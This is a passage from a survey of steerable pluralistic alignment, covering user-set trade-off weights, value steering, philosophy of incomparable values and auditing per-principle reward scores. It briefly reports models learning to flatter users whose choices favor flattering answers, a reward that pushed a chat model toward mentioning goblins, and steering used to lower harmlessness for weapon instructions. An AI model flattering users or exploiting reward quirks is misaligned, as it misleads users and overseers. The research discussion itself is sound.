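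Wu and Bodhwani (2026) use the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. An Overton-pluralistic model would explain the arguments for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping current access. A steerable model told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility would argue consistently from that priority. If residents were split 50, 30 and 20 percent among the three positions, a distributionally pluralistic model would take each one at those rates.

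Steering has to be faithful as well as noticeable. A model that answers with stereotypes when told to speak for a group has changed its answer without representing the group. Researchers also disagree about whether tailoring a model to one person counts as steerable pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as such, but Wu and Bodhwani distinguish the two, because predicting what one user likes doesn't show that a system represents the disagreements in a population.

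Sorensen and colleagues also define steerability for trade-offs. Given a list of rules for combining scores, a model steered to one rule should score at least as high by that rule as it does when steered to any other. For example, a model steered to weight helpfulness at 70 percent and harmlessness at 30 percent should have a 70/30 total at least as high as the same model steered to 60/40 or 80/20.

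### What "70 percent helpful" decides

A user who chooses 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness makes one point of harmlessness worth three sevenths of a point of helpfulness. This trade-off depends on the units of the two scores, which most users will never have seen. The user also can't tell from the percentages how helpful or harmless the answers will be.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) show how far the two can diverge. They trained eleven versions of Alpaca-7B, nearly all with MODPO, at different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. They then used the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF to grade the answers to about 700 test prompts, some adversarial. A cost above zero means that an answer is unsafe.

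| Weight on helpfulness | Average helpfulness | Average cost (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.24 | −2.37 |
| 0.1 | −0.22 | 2.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 2.10 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 5.54 |
| 0.4 | 2.42 | 5.82 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 7.94 |
| 0.6 | 4.47 | 9.86 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 | 10.58 |
| 0.8 | 5.80 | 11.76 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 | 11.97 |
| 1 | 8.48 | 13.20 |

The 70/30 model's helpfulness score is 54 percent of the way from the lowest to the highest, but its cost is only 17 percent of the way from the highest to the lowest. It is also worse than the 60/40 model on both scores. Equal changes in weight have unequal effects on cost. The first tenth of weight on helpfulness raises the cost by 4.9 points, while the step from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it by 0.2. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each version only once, so some of the irregularities may be due to chance.

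If we apply the weights to these scores, the models fail Sorensen and colleagues' test. The 70/30 model's total is 0.7 × 3.54 − 0.3 × 10.58, or −0.70, while the model trained only for helpfulness has a 70/30 total of 1.98, the highest of the eleven. Training may still have worked as intended, because MODPO applied the weights to a different set of reward scores, with different units from those used for grading. But a user who asks for 70/30 can't tell which units apply.

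Users get even less control by stating numbers in a prompt to an ordinary chat model. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested requests to change qualities of a text, such as reading difficulty and formality. In all the models tested, including GPT-4.1, the changes had severe side effects on other qualities. Specifying the request on a scale from 1 to 10 helped only slightly.

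Users may also give weights that don't express what they want. Someone looking for a flat may say that rent matters more than the distance to work. But if all the flats cost nearly the same, rent should hardly affect the choice, so a sensible weight depends on how much the options differ. Decision researchers have long doubted that people adjust for this. Two experiments in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) found that people seemed to have a plausible range in mind and were unwilling to change their weights when the set of options changed. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* compared several ways of asking people for weights. Directly stated weights responded significantly less to the range than *swing weights*, for which people judge how much it would matter to move each attribute from its worst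 level to its best.

A user who types a percentage into a prompt is stating a weight directly. A developer could get closer to a swing weight by showing the user the least and most harmless answers the model would give, and asking how much helpfulness they would give up to move from the first to the second.

### Choosing among answers

Another approach is to infer the weights from users' choices between answers. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) proposes this because people may struggle to express their priorities as precise numbers. Suppose a user prefers an answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness to one that scores 0.5 and 0.7. If the user judges by a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1, the weight on helpfulness must be above about 0.56.

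Oh and colleagues' program begins by treating all weights as equally likely. It then shows the user the two answers that, by its estimate, the user is about equally likely to choose, so each choice counts against roughly half of the remaining possibilities. With two principles and no mistakes, five choices would narrow the weight to a range of about three percentage points. Because people make mistakes, the program lowers the probability of weights that conflict with a choice but doesn't rule them out. Oh and colleagues tested it on simulated users who chose according to hidden weights. The tests show that the method can recover weights that exist, but not whether real people have stable ones.

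*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) did involve real users. Its method needs 10 to 20 choices from each new user, and its answers won 67 percent of comparisons with GPT-4o's defaults. This is evidence that a few choices can improve answers for the person who made them, though the study didn't compare the method with letting people set weights directly.

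The resulting weights are hard to interpret. Shenfeld and colleagues learn a set of base scores from many people's choices rather than starting from named principles such as honesty, and different sets of base scores and weights can produce exactly the same predictions. A user gets more suitable answers but no setting for how much honesty counts.

*ParetoChat* (2026), an interface for optimization problems, shows users the weights and lets them refer to examples. A user who had seen several solutions asked for one "between 2 and 3", and the system translated this into weights of 0.47, 0.44 and 0.09 on three objectives. This resembles the decision-support case, in which a committee compares finished options. With a language model, however, the examples cover only a few prompts, so a person who picks a setting from answers about cooking hasn't seen how the model answers questions about medicine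 with that setting.

### Which principles need a control

Asking users to choose between two principles is pointless if one model can serve both equally well. Tsoi and Dönmez tried to predict when one model can. They paired helpfulness with four other attributes from HelpSteer, rated by people, and three from UltraFeedback, rated by GPT-4. For verbosity, they trained models towards both longer and shorter answers.

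They took two measurements before training with MODPO. The *conflict rate* is the share of answer pairs in the dataset, excluding ties, for which the two attributes favor different answers. The *score correlation* is the correlation between the two attributes' ArmoRM scores on the starting model's answers to a set of prompts. A low conflict rate and a high correlation should mean that training can improve both attributes. They then trained a model at each of five or six weights and used ArmoRM to score its answers to 400 new prompts.

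| Attribute paired with helpfulness | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.98 | 0.03 | All |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.91 | 0.07 | All |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 of 5 |
| Verbosity, longer (HelpSteer) | −0.16 | 0.23 | 1 of 6 |
| Verbosity, shorter (HelpSteer) | 0.16 | 0.77 | None |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.85 | 0.18 | None |
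| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 0.88 | 0.16 | None |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.81 | 0.19 | None |

The predictions were right for HelpSteer, where correctness and coherence improved along with helpfulness at every weight, and helpfulness fell as answers got shorter. They were wrong for UltraFeedback, where the second attribute got worse at every weight despite the high correlations.

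The UltraFeedback models' answers had grown long and repetitive. They averaged as many as 970 words, compared with 234 for the starting model, and in the worst cases over 95 percent of answers repeated some sequence of four words or word fragments. Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers from the same models with a penalty on repetition. The UltraFeedback answers became less than half as long, and their scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on both attributes. The average HelpSteer scores barely changed. One possible cause is that GPT-4's ratings track length more closely than people's ratings do.

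When the penalty was applied, the models' answers scored higher than the starting model's on honesty and instruction-following at every weight, although the gains for honesty were under 0.02. They still scored lower on truthfulness at every weight, so repetition doesn't explain the whole failure. The penalty also changed one of the HelpSteer results, with models trained for longer answers now beating the starting model on helpfulness at every weight instead of just one. Some of the apparent trade-offs therefore came from how the models generated text. ArmoRM graded both sets of answers, so an independent judge would have to confirm that the new ones are better.

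Tsoi and Dönmez recommend offering a control only for attributes that still conflict after such checks, and they call a control that trades correctness against helpfulness a "false choice". Their results support this for HelpSteer, but the two measurements alone aren't enough to establish it for other data.

They also tested two ways to handle a requested weight that no model was trained on, both of which take little compute. One uses the trained model with the nearest weight, and the other averages the parameters of the two neighboring models. With helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives, they measured the average gap between each substitute and a model trained at the requested weight.

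| Substitute | Gap in helpfulness | Gap in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Average of two neighbors | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Averaging came closer to direct training overall, but neither method matched it reliably. A model that differs from the directly trained one isn't necessarily worse. At a weight of 0.7, the averaged model had a helpfulness score of 5.09 and a cost score of 10.86, while the directly trained model scored 3.54 and 10.58. Many users would prefer the averaged model, even though it isn't what direct training at the requested weight produces.

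### Steering named values to a set strength

Weights divide a fixed total, so giving more to one principle takes some from another. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) instead requested a separate strength for each value. They took 32 values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, moral foundations theory, a list of duties and a list of rights. In one version of the prompt, they told a model to answer as someone who strongly values (+2), slightly values (+1), slightly rejects (−1) or strongly rejects (−2) a given value.

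To measure the result, a judge model ranks the answer among five reference texts of known strength, then repeats this with other reference texts. A statistical model converts the rankings into a score from −10 to 10. Kim and colleagues use rankings because direct ratings were unstable. With direct ratings, several models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value in 48 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for rankings. Scores for different values don't share a common scale, so a 5 for security isn't necessarily as strong as a 5 for freedom.

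Across 500 prompts, ten models differed greatly in how far they could be steered. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were hard to steer, especially towards rejecting a value. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 moved furthest, and could be steered strongly against benevolence and universalism (Schwartz's term for concern for all people and nature). All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

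The values also differed in how they responded to steering. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Hedonism and most of the rights could be raised but were hard to lower. Security was already high by default, so steering mostly lowered it. A slider with the same five positions for every value would therefore have very different effects depending on the value.

Combining values reduced control further. Two similar values roughly added up, but when two values were opposed, the models tended to favor one of them. With five values set to some arrangement of +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, the value at +2 largely determined the result, so a user who sets all five may in practice be choosing only the highest. Negative settings mostly weakened a value without reversing it, and some positive settings did not work. Conformity could decrease when the user asked for a little of it and a lot of universalism.

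### Who may set which weight

One argument for letting users choose the weights is that people disagree about priorities. A developer who trains on averaged preferences decides whose priorities prevail, and people who don't share them get a less useful model. Sorensen and colleagues point to evidence that many language models lean towards the views of wealthy, liberal, white American men. Separate controls would shift some of that power from developers to users and make the trade-offs explicit. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes steerable pluralism as emphasizing "user sovereignty".

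The person who sets the weights may not be the person who reads the answers. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies steerable pluralism to organizations, each of which may want a model to follow its own policy. If a hospital sets the weights for its patients, for example, the patients gain no control. The organization also may not be able to tell from the answers alone whether a model follows its policy. In one of the paper's domains, models reached similar accuracy even though they followed an organization's decision process to very different degrees.

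The main argument for limiting users' choice of weights is that some choices could harm other people. A user who wants short answers only misses some detail, but a user who lowers the weight on harmlessness to get instructions for a weapon puts others at risk. Kim and colleagues warn that people could use value steering to amplify harmful ideologies. It is harder to say whether honesty needs a limit, because a person may want comforting answers for private use but can also pass a false claim on to others.

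Flattery is a problem even when nobody else is affected. A system that infers weights from a user's choices will learn to flatter if the user tends to pick flattering answers, as the raters in Williams's data apparently did. An explicit control at least lets users decide whether they want flattery, though some will choose it.

Critics also worry that people will steer models towards what they already believe and lose contact with other views. Sorensen and colleagues argue that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, which favors Overton pluralism on contested questions. Steering doesn't have to isolate users, since they can also ask for the best case against their own position, but whether they would do so is an empirical question.

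The usual compromise is to let users choose within fixed limits. Sorensen and colleagues want systems that people can align to many attributes "within an acceptable range", but concede that deciding what is acceptable can be subjective or arbitrary. Tsoi and Dönmez would let the people affected decide which trade-offs to offer.

A minimum weight on harmlessness would be a poor way to enforce such a limit. In Tsoi and Dönmez's tests, even the model with 90 percent of the weight on harmlessness had an average cost of 2.53, where anything above zero counts as unsafe. A limit on the cost itself, or a veto on certain answers, restricts the model regardless of the weights the user picks. The developer would still have to test combinations of settings, because a strong setting for one value can weaken another that the user never meant to change.

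## Incommensurable values and Pareto incomparability

A developer who lets users set the weight on safety anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 accepts that some pairs of answers will rank differently for different users. Every pair may have a correct ranking that some users miss, or some pairs may have no correct ranking, even for one person who knows all the facts. Philosophers discuss pairs with no correct ranking under the term "incommensurability". The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) observes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that the term covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Two options are *unranked* if neither is better and they are not equally good. Unranked options are *incomparable* if no other positive comparison holds between them.

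### The small-improvement argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for incommensurable options in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one. But the improved legal career doesn't seem better either, so the original two careers were not equally good.

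This is now known as the small-improvement argument, and Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, call it the most influential argument in the field. It depends on the judgment that the improved career still isn't better. A skeptic can reply that one career is better and the person can't tell which. Andersson and Herlitz doubt that ignorance explains every case, because no amount of study seems likely to settle whether music is a higher art than sculpture.

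Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. He also argued that refusing to compare some things is part of valuing them. For example, people feel indignant if someone offers them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks a person who would put a price on companionship isn't capable of having it. He doesn't think companionship is worth more than any sum, since that would make everyone who chooses money irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Chang objects that Raz's account makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

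### Parity

Chang agrees that some options are unranked but thinks people can still compare them. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she argues for a fourth relation, *parity*, besides better, worse and equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal.

To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, Chang imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is plainly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang then assumes that a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. Going back up the line one sculptor at a time, it follows that Mozart is comparable with all of them, including Michelangelo.

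The weak point of Chang's argument is that it repeats a small step. A similar argument seems to show that a single grain of sand is a heap, because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. The philosopher Luke Elson has asked whether Chang's argument fails in the same way.

### Broome's reply

John Broome thinks incommensurability is just vagueness. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, he compares a reddish orange with colors ranging from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange and bluish purple definitely isn't, but "redder" is too vague to settle the question for some colors in between. A *sharpening* is one acceptable way of making the word precise, and a claim is definitely true if it is true under every sharpening.

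Broome treats "better" in the same way. The legal career is better under some sharpenings, and the musical career is better under others. A small improvement to the legal career may make it better under a few more sharpenings but not all of them, so the improved career still isn't definitely better. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument on its own is consistent with this explanation.

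Broome's original case for the vagueness view relied on a "collapsing principle": if it is definite that A is not better than B, but not definite that B is not better than A, then B is definitely better. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* gives a counterexample that Broome now accepts. Suppose a traveler prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and has no other preferences about size. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France might be better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, and therefore definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Broome still thinks the principle may hold in common cases, but he now relies mainly on other arguments. Elson's *Incommensurability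 as Vagueness* also defends the vagueness view without the principle.

Chang's main objection is that people can settle a vague question by decree. If it is unclear whether a man is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and nothing is left to find out. But if we stipulate that a career in banking is better than one in interior design, the question of how the careers compare remains open. The objection is strongest against the idea that the vagueness lies only in the word "better". Broome's supporters could reply that people resist the decree because a career matters more than a label. Chang answers that the question remains open whatever people feel about it, but Broome's supporters are unlikely to accept this.

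### When each answer wins on something

Two answers are *Pareto-incomparable* if each scores higher than the other on at least one principle. This differs from the relations Raz and Chang describe because it can hold even when one answer is obviously better. Suppose one answer scores 8 for helpfulness and 7.9 for safety, and another scores 1 for helpfulness and 8 for safety. They are Pareto-incomparable, yet few people would give up seven points of helpfulness for a tenth of a point of safety. Chang calls similar pairs notable and nominal cases. An outstanding example of one value, such as Mozart, usually beats a feeble example of another, such as the last sculptor in the line.

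Pareto dominance can even appear to pass Raz's test, but this shows only that dominance leaves many pairs of answers undecided. Suppose a helpful answer, H, scores (8, 4) and a safe answer, S, scores (4, 8). Neither dominates the other. An improved version of H, H+, scores (8.2, 4.2) and dominates H but not S. A Pareto front with thousands of points is therefore no evidence that the values behind it are incomparable.

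The two relations are still connected. Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, defend Strong Pareto, the principle that an option is better overall if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all others. If Strong Pareto is right, and every principle gives definite scores, then H and S can be unranked only if each scores higher on some principle. But H and S can still be ranked when each scores higher on some principle, as the notable and nominal cases show.

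Chang rejects Strong Pareto because too much of one good can spoil the whole. If a life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, raising pleasure to 100 might make the life worse by unbalancing it. Hedden and Muñoz reply that if imbalance makes a life worse, balance is a third respect in which lives can be good or bad. If balance scores −2 times the gap between pleasure and meaning, the lives score (50, 50, 0) and (100, 50, −100), so the more pleasant life no longer dominates. They treat "too much" talent or courage similarly, by counting closeness to the ideal amount, if there is one.

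Some attributes in alignment datasets, such as verbosity, fail this requirement, because a longer answer isn't better just for being longer. If two answers tie on correctness, the one that scores higher for verbosity dominates numerically, but Strong Pareto doesn't imply that it is better. Before comparing reward vectors by dominance, a developer would have to replace verbosity with something like closeness to the right length.

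### A set of admissible weights

One fixed weighting ranks every pair of answers, including pairs that seem to have no ranking. Pareto dominance ranks too few pairs, since it leaves the obvious case unranked. A *set of admissible weights* lies between them. One answer is better than another if its weighted total is at least as high under every weighting in the set and higher under at least one.

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann dropped the usual assumption that a rational person can rank any two options. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok extended his work in 2004. They proved that if such a person's preferences between gambles satisfy the other standard conditions, a set of utility functions can represent them, and the person prefers one gamble to another only when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. With several principles, each admissible list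 of weights plays the role of one utility function.

Suppose every safety weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible. A weighted total changes linearly with the weight, so checking the two ends of the range is enough.

| Answer (helpfulness, safety) | Total, safety weight 0.4 | Total, safety weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| H: (8, 4) | 6.40 | 5.60 |
| H+: (8.2, 4.2) | 6.60 | 5.80 |
| S: (4, 8) | 5.60 | 6.40 |
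| (8, 7.9) | 7.96 | 7.94 |
| (1, 8) | 3.80 | 5.20 |

H wins at a safety weight of 0.4 and S wins at 0.6, so they are unranked. H+ is better than H under every weight but still unranked against S, as the small-improvement argument requires. H would need to gain 0.8 points on both principles to become better than S. (8, 7.9) beats (1, 8) unless the safety weight is above about 0.986.

The width of the range determines how many pairs are unranked. With a single weight, every pair is ranked or tied. If the range covers every weight from 0 to 1, the rule becomes Pareto dominance. Choosing the limits of 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore a value judgment, though a less demanding one than choosing a single weight.

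This range of weights also makes a point of safety worth between two thirds of a point and one and a half points of helpfulness, so a large enough gain in helpfulness always makes up for a loss of safety. Raz's view of money and companionship rules out any such exchange rate. To represent a refusal to trade safety away, the set of weights would have to include a safety weight of 1, so that no gain in helpfulness could make a less safe answer better. This is weaker than a veto, because the two answers might be left unranked.

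### Whether the set represents parity or vagueness

The rule for weights has the same form as Broome's account of vagueness if we treat each admissible weight as a sharpening. On that reading, the safety weight is imprecise, and H is neither definitely better nor definitely worse than S.

The same set also fits the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's theory of parity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his theory holds that one option is better than another if rationality requires everyone to prefer it, and that two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. Each admissible weight then stands for a permissible set of priorities. H and S are on a par, and it is false that either is better.

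The two readings disagree about sequences of choices. Broome's example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France who had to choose between caring for his mother and leaving to join the Free French. In a version with H and S, someone chooses S over H+ on Monday and H over S on Tuesday. Both pairs are unranked, yet the person ends up with H after passing up H+, which is better than H under every weight.

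S is at least as good as H+ only if the safety weight is 0.525 or more, and H is at least as good as S only if it is 0.5 or less. No admissible weight meets both conditions, so at least one of the choices was wrong. Broome concludes that the person definitely did something wrong, even if nobody can say on which day. If both pairs are on a par, each choice taken alone was permissible, and a defender of parity needs a separate rule to explain what went wrong. Rabinowicz proposes a rule against circular preferences. Broome finds the available explanations of this rule unsatisfactory and argues that vagueness clearly explains why the person goes wrong. But there may be no mistake to explain if the person changed their mind for good reasons on Tuesday.

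Both accounts may also be right about different cases. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out truly unranked options, and adds vagueness to a model that allows several kinds of them. The limits of the range of admissible weights could likewise be vague. For example, weights from 0.4 to 0.6 might be definitely admissible, and weights a little outside that range might be borderline.

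Hedden and Muñoz use "incommensurability" as a general term for parity, incomparability and related ideas, without choosing between these accounts. They show that the same mistake is possible on any of them. The mistake is to ignore a respect in which options are unranked and let the other respects decide. In their example, borrowed from the philosopher Caspar Hare, three people can each live as a philosopher or as a journalist. The two lives are unranked, and a plus marks a slightly better version of a life.

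| Person | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Journalist | Philosopher+ | Philosopher |
| Second | Philosopher | Journalist | Philosopher+ |
| Third | Philosopher+ | Philosopher | Journalist |

A is better than B for the third person, B is better than C for the first, and C is better than A for the second. Each pair is unranked for the other two people. If unranked respects don't count, A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Hedden and Muñoz conclude that when two options are unranked in one respect, this can itself count against either being better overall. A language-model judge could cause the same cycle. If it returns "no clear winner" on harmlessness and the developer's program treats this as a tie, the program will rank the two responses on the remaining principles alone, which it shouldn't do.

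### What an even split can mean

Ordinary preference training cannot represent unranked pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula treats every even split as meaning the two answers are equally good. But raters could also split evenly because the answers are on a par and they pick one arbitrarily, because they don't know enough to judge, or because half of them firmly prefer each answer. The recorded choices can be identical in all four situations, so even unlimited data on that one pair would not distinguish them.

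Other questions could separate some of them.

| Reason for the even split | Asking the same rater again | Slightly improving one answer | Giving raters more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Arbitrary choices | The improved answer wins | Still an even split |
| Parity | Arbitrary choices | Still about even | Still an even split |
| Ignorance | Guesses | May still be about even | One answer may win |
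| Divided raters | The same choice as before | Still about even | Still about even, if they disagree about values |

The table describes ideal raters. Real raters may repeat an arbitrary choice out of habit or overlook a small improvement. None of these questions can distinguish parity from vagueness, since the small-improvement argument is consistent with both. Letting raters declare a tie is of limited help, because they may do so both when answers are equally good and when they can't rank them.

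A preference model trained on all these comparisons will produce a ranking that the comparisons don't support. Suppose raters choose H+ over H 95 percent of the time, but split evenly between H and S and between H+ and S. No Bradley-Terry scores fit this, because the even split between H and S requires equal scores, and H+ would then beat S as often as it beats H. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives H+ a score of about 0.66, S a score of 0 and H a score of −0.66. The model then predicts that raters will choose H+ over S, and S over H, 66 percent of the time, although they have no preference in either case. A single safety weight between 0.5 and 0.525 would produce the same ranking, so a policy trained on these scores would act on a weight that nobody chose.

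Learning a set of weights avoids inventing a ranking, but the set may not represent parity. A developer could estimate a weight for each rater, treat the whole range as admissible, and count one answer as better only if it is better by every rater's weights. If the raters are divided, that range reflects their disagreement and doesn't show that any one of them regards H and S as on a par. If the range comes from statistical uncertainty about a single user, it should shrink as the user makes more choices, whereas a range that represents parity should not.

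### Choosing between unranked answers

An assistant has to reply even when its possible answers are unranked. The usual theory of rational choice requires choosing an option that is at least as good as every alternative, but there may be no such option. The economist Amartya Sen's more lenient rule permits any option that isn't worse than another available one. If H, H+ and S are available, it excludes H and permits the other two. Andersson and Herlitz describe a stricter rule of Broome's, which permits an option only if it is at least as good as all the alternatives under at least one sharpening.

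Sen's and Broome's rules treat compromises differently. Suppose the options are H, S and a middling answer that scores (5.9, 5.9), and so totals 5.9 under every weight. H's total falls to 5.6 at one end of the range of weights, and S's total falls to 5.6 at the other end. Neither beats the middling answer under every weight, so Sen's rule permits it. But under every weight, at least one of H and S totals 6 or more, so the middling answer is never the best and Broome's rule forbids it. Sen's rule therefore allows a trade-off that no weighted sum would select, without using a minimum or a veto.

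Chang thinks Sen's rule isn't enough, because a choice needs the support of some positive comparison. On her view, parity is such a comparison, so it justifies choosing either option, but nothing justifies a choice between incomparable options. An assistant that followed Chang would have to know whether the options were on a par or incomparable, and it couldn't tell that from the numbers alone.

An assistant could also pick at random. As with the blunt and flattering answers, a fair coin toss between H and S has better average scores than the middling answer. Random choice favors neither principle over many conversations, but it can cause the sequence problem across prompts. Suppose an assistant picks S over H+ for one user and H over S for another. The chosen answers' scores add up to (12, 12) and the rejected answers' to (12.2, 12.2), so the assistant does worse on both principles, although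 neither choice was wrong by Sen's rule. Using the same admissible weight for every prompt avoids this loss, consistent with the result that Pareto-optimal policies imply weights.

Asking the user is better suited to parity as Chang understands it. She thinks that when a person's existing reasons don't settle a choice, the person can create a new reason by committing to an option. An assistant that chooses silently takes away that opportunity. After a user picks S over H+, the assistant could rule out safety weights below 0.525. S would then beat H in later choices, so the assistant would not give H to a user who had already passed up H+.

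This treats the choice as a commitment. Chang recognizes that people sometimes "drift" into an option without committing, and a program that infers weights from choices can't easily distinguish the two. Asking also takes the user's time, and it doesn't settle a conflict that affects other people. The assistant also has to detect that the answers are unranked before it can ask. A single reward rarely gives two answers exactly equal scores, and a small difference in score doesn't show whether the answers are unranked or one is slightly better.

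### A small gain under uncertainty

*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) raises a puzzle about unranked options and risk. Suppose trips to Iceland and Seoul are unranked, and remain unranked if either one comes with a better meal. A fair coin has decided which trip is in which of two sealed envelopes. The red envelope also contains a voucher for the meal, whichever trip it holds.

| Coin | Red envelope | Blue envelope |
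|---|---|---|
| Heads | Iceland and the meal | Seoul |
| Tails | Seoul and the meal | Iceland |

Hare thinks you should take the red envelope, because it offers the same chances of the same trips, plus a meal. The opposing argument is that if you could look inside the envelopes, you would find two unranked options whether the coin had landed heads or tails. You know in advance that the full facts would give you no reason to prefer red, so it is hard to see why not knowing them should give you one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus on which argument is right.

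Applying a set of weights to average scores gives Hare's answer. Suppose H and S are the trips and the meal adds 0.2 points to each score. The red envelope then averages (6.2, 6.2) and the blue one (6, 6), so red is better under every weight. Applying the set only to the results for heads and tails separately gives no reason to take one envelope over the other.

The same puzzle comes up when a developer decides whether to replace one model with another. Suppose the old model answers half of all prompts with S and the other half with H. The new model answers the first half with H+ and the second half with an improved S that scores (4.2, 8.2). The new model has higher average scores on both principles, so training on averages favors it. But on every prompt the two models' answers are unranked, so no user could say that the new model had given them a better answer.

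## What per-principle scores let an auditor check

A developer who replaces one model with another because its average scores are higher may have to show an auditor what improved. Separate scores for each principle make this easier than a single total does, and developers of such rewards often call them interpretable or auditable. But keeping the scores separate guarantees only that people can read them. An auditor still needs evidence that each score measures the principle it is named after, and separate evidence that the trained model behaves consistently with its scores.

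### What a record of the scores shows

Suppose a developer saves a record for every answer used in training. Each record contains the score for each principle, the weights, the combining rule, the total, and the version of the reward model or judge. The table compares two answers to the same prompt, one from early in training and one from later. The combining rule is a weighted sum.

| Principle | Weight | Early answer | Later answer | Contribution to the change |
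|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Honesty | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.012 |
| Detail | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.100 |
| Total | | 0.650 | 0.738 | +0.088 |

Someone who saw only the totals would think the policy had improved. The record shows that the entire rise came from extra detail and that honesty fell slightly. An auditor can also recompute the totals, but needs the combining rule to do so, since taking the minimum score would give 0.30 and 0.70. The version matters because a newer judge may score the same answer differently, as happened with Sunkavalli's essays. Weights can also change between versions. Raising the weight on honesty from 0.3 to 0.4 would add 0.08 to the total even if the honesty score stayed at 0.80.

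Wang and colleagues designed ArmoRM with this use in mind. They imagine a reward model that bases 40 percent of a high score on helpfulness and 60 percent on length. A person could see the bias and make the model count only helpfulness. Such percentages are less reliable than differences between answers' scores, because they depend on where each scale starts. In the table, detail accounts for 22 percent of the later answer's total. If the detail scale ran from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the figure would be 38 percent, but detail would still contribute 0.100 to the change.

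OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation of this kind. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers. Months later, OpenAI noticed that the habit was strongest among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. These users received 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. The company then took answers generated during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers with these creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined. OpenAI removed this reward and filtered the training data.

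With only a total reward score, OpenAI could have learned that training favored mentions of goblins, but not which reward was responsible. Even with separate scores, staff had to suspect goblins before they could look for them, because the Nerdy reward's name didn't suggest creatures. By the time they found the cause, GPT-5.5 had already started training.

### Whether a score measures what its name says

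According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, a measure has *construct validity* if it represents what matters about the thing it is supposed to measure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and to change its verdict when a minimal edit alters that quality.

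An auditor could test an honesty score with the sentence "Ginger tea will not cure strep throat". Rewording it more kindly should not change the score, but deleting "not" should lower it sharply. A faulty head that gave every answer 0.5 would pass the first test but fail the second.

High agreement with existing labels is a poor substitute for these tests. Chen and colleagues tried models that used only the surface form of answers, and these reproduced 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public datasets. In one of the datasets, human votes from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, the figure was 67.4 percent. A judge could therefore match many labels without using the content of the answers.

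Writing edited pairs by hand is slow. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, have GPT-4o rewrite each answer to change one attribute and nothing else. GPT-4o tends to make other changes anyway, such as fixing typos, so they ask it to rewrite the result back again and compare the two rewritten versions. If $\text{Re}(y,1)$ is answer $y$ rewritten to have the attribute and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ is the answer rewritten to lack it, the estimated effect for an answer that started with the attribute is

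$$R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

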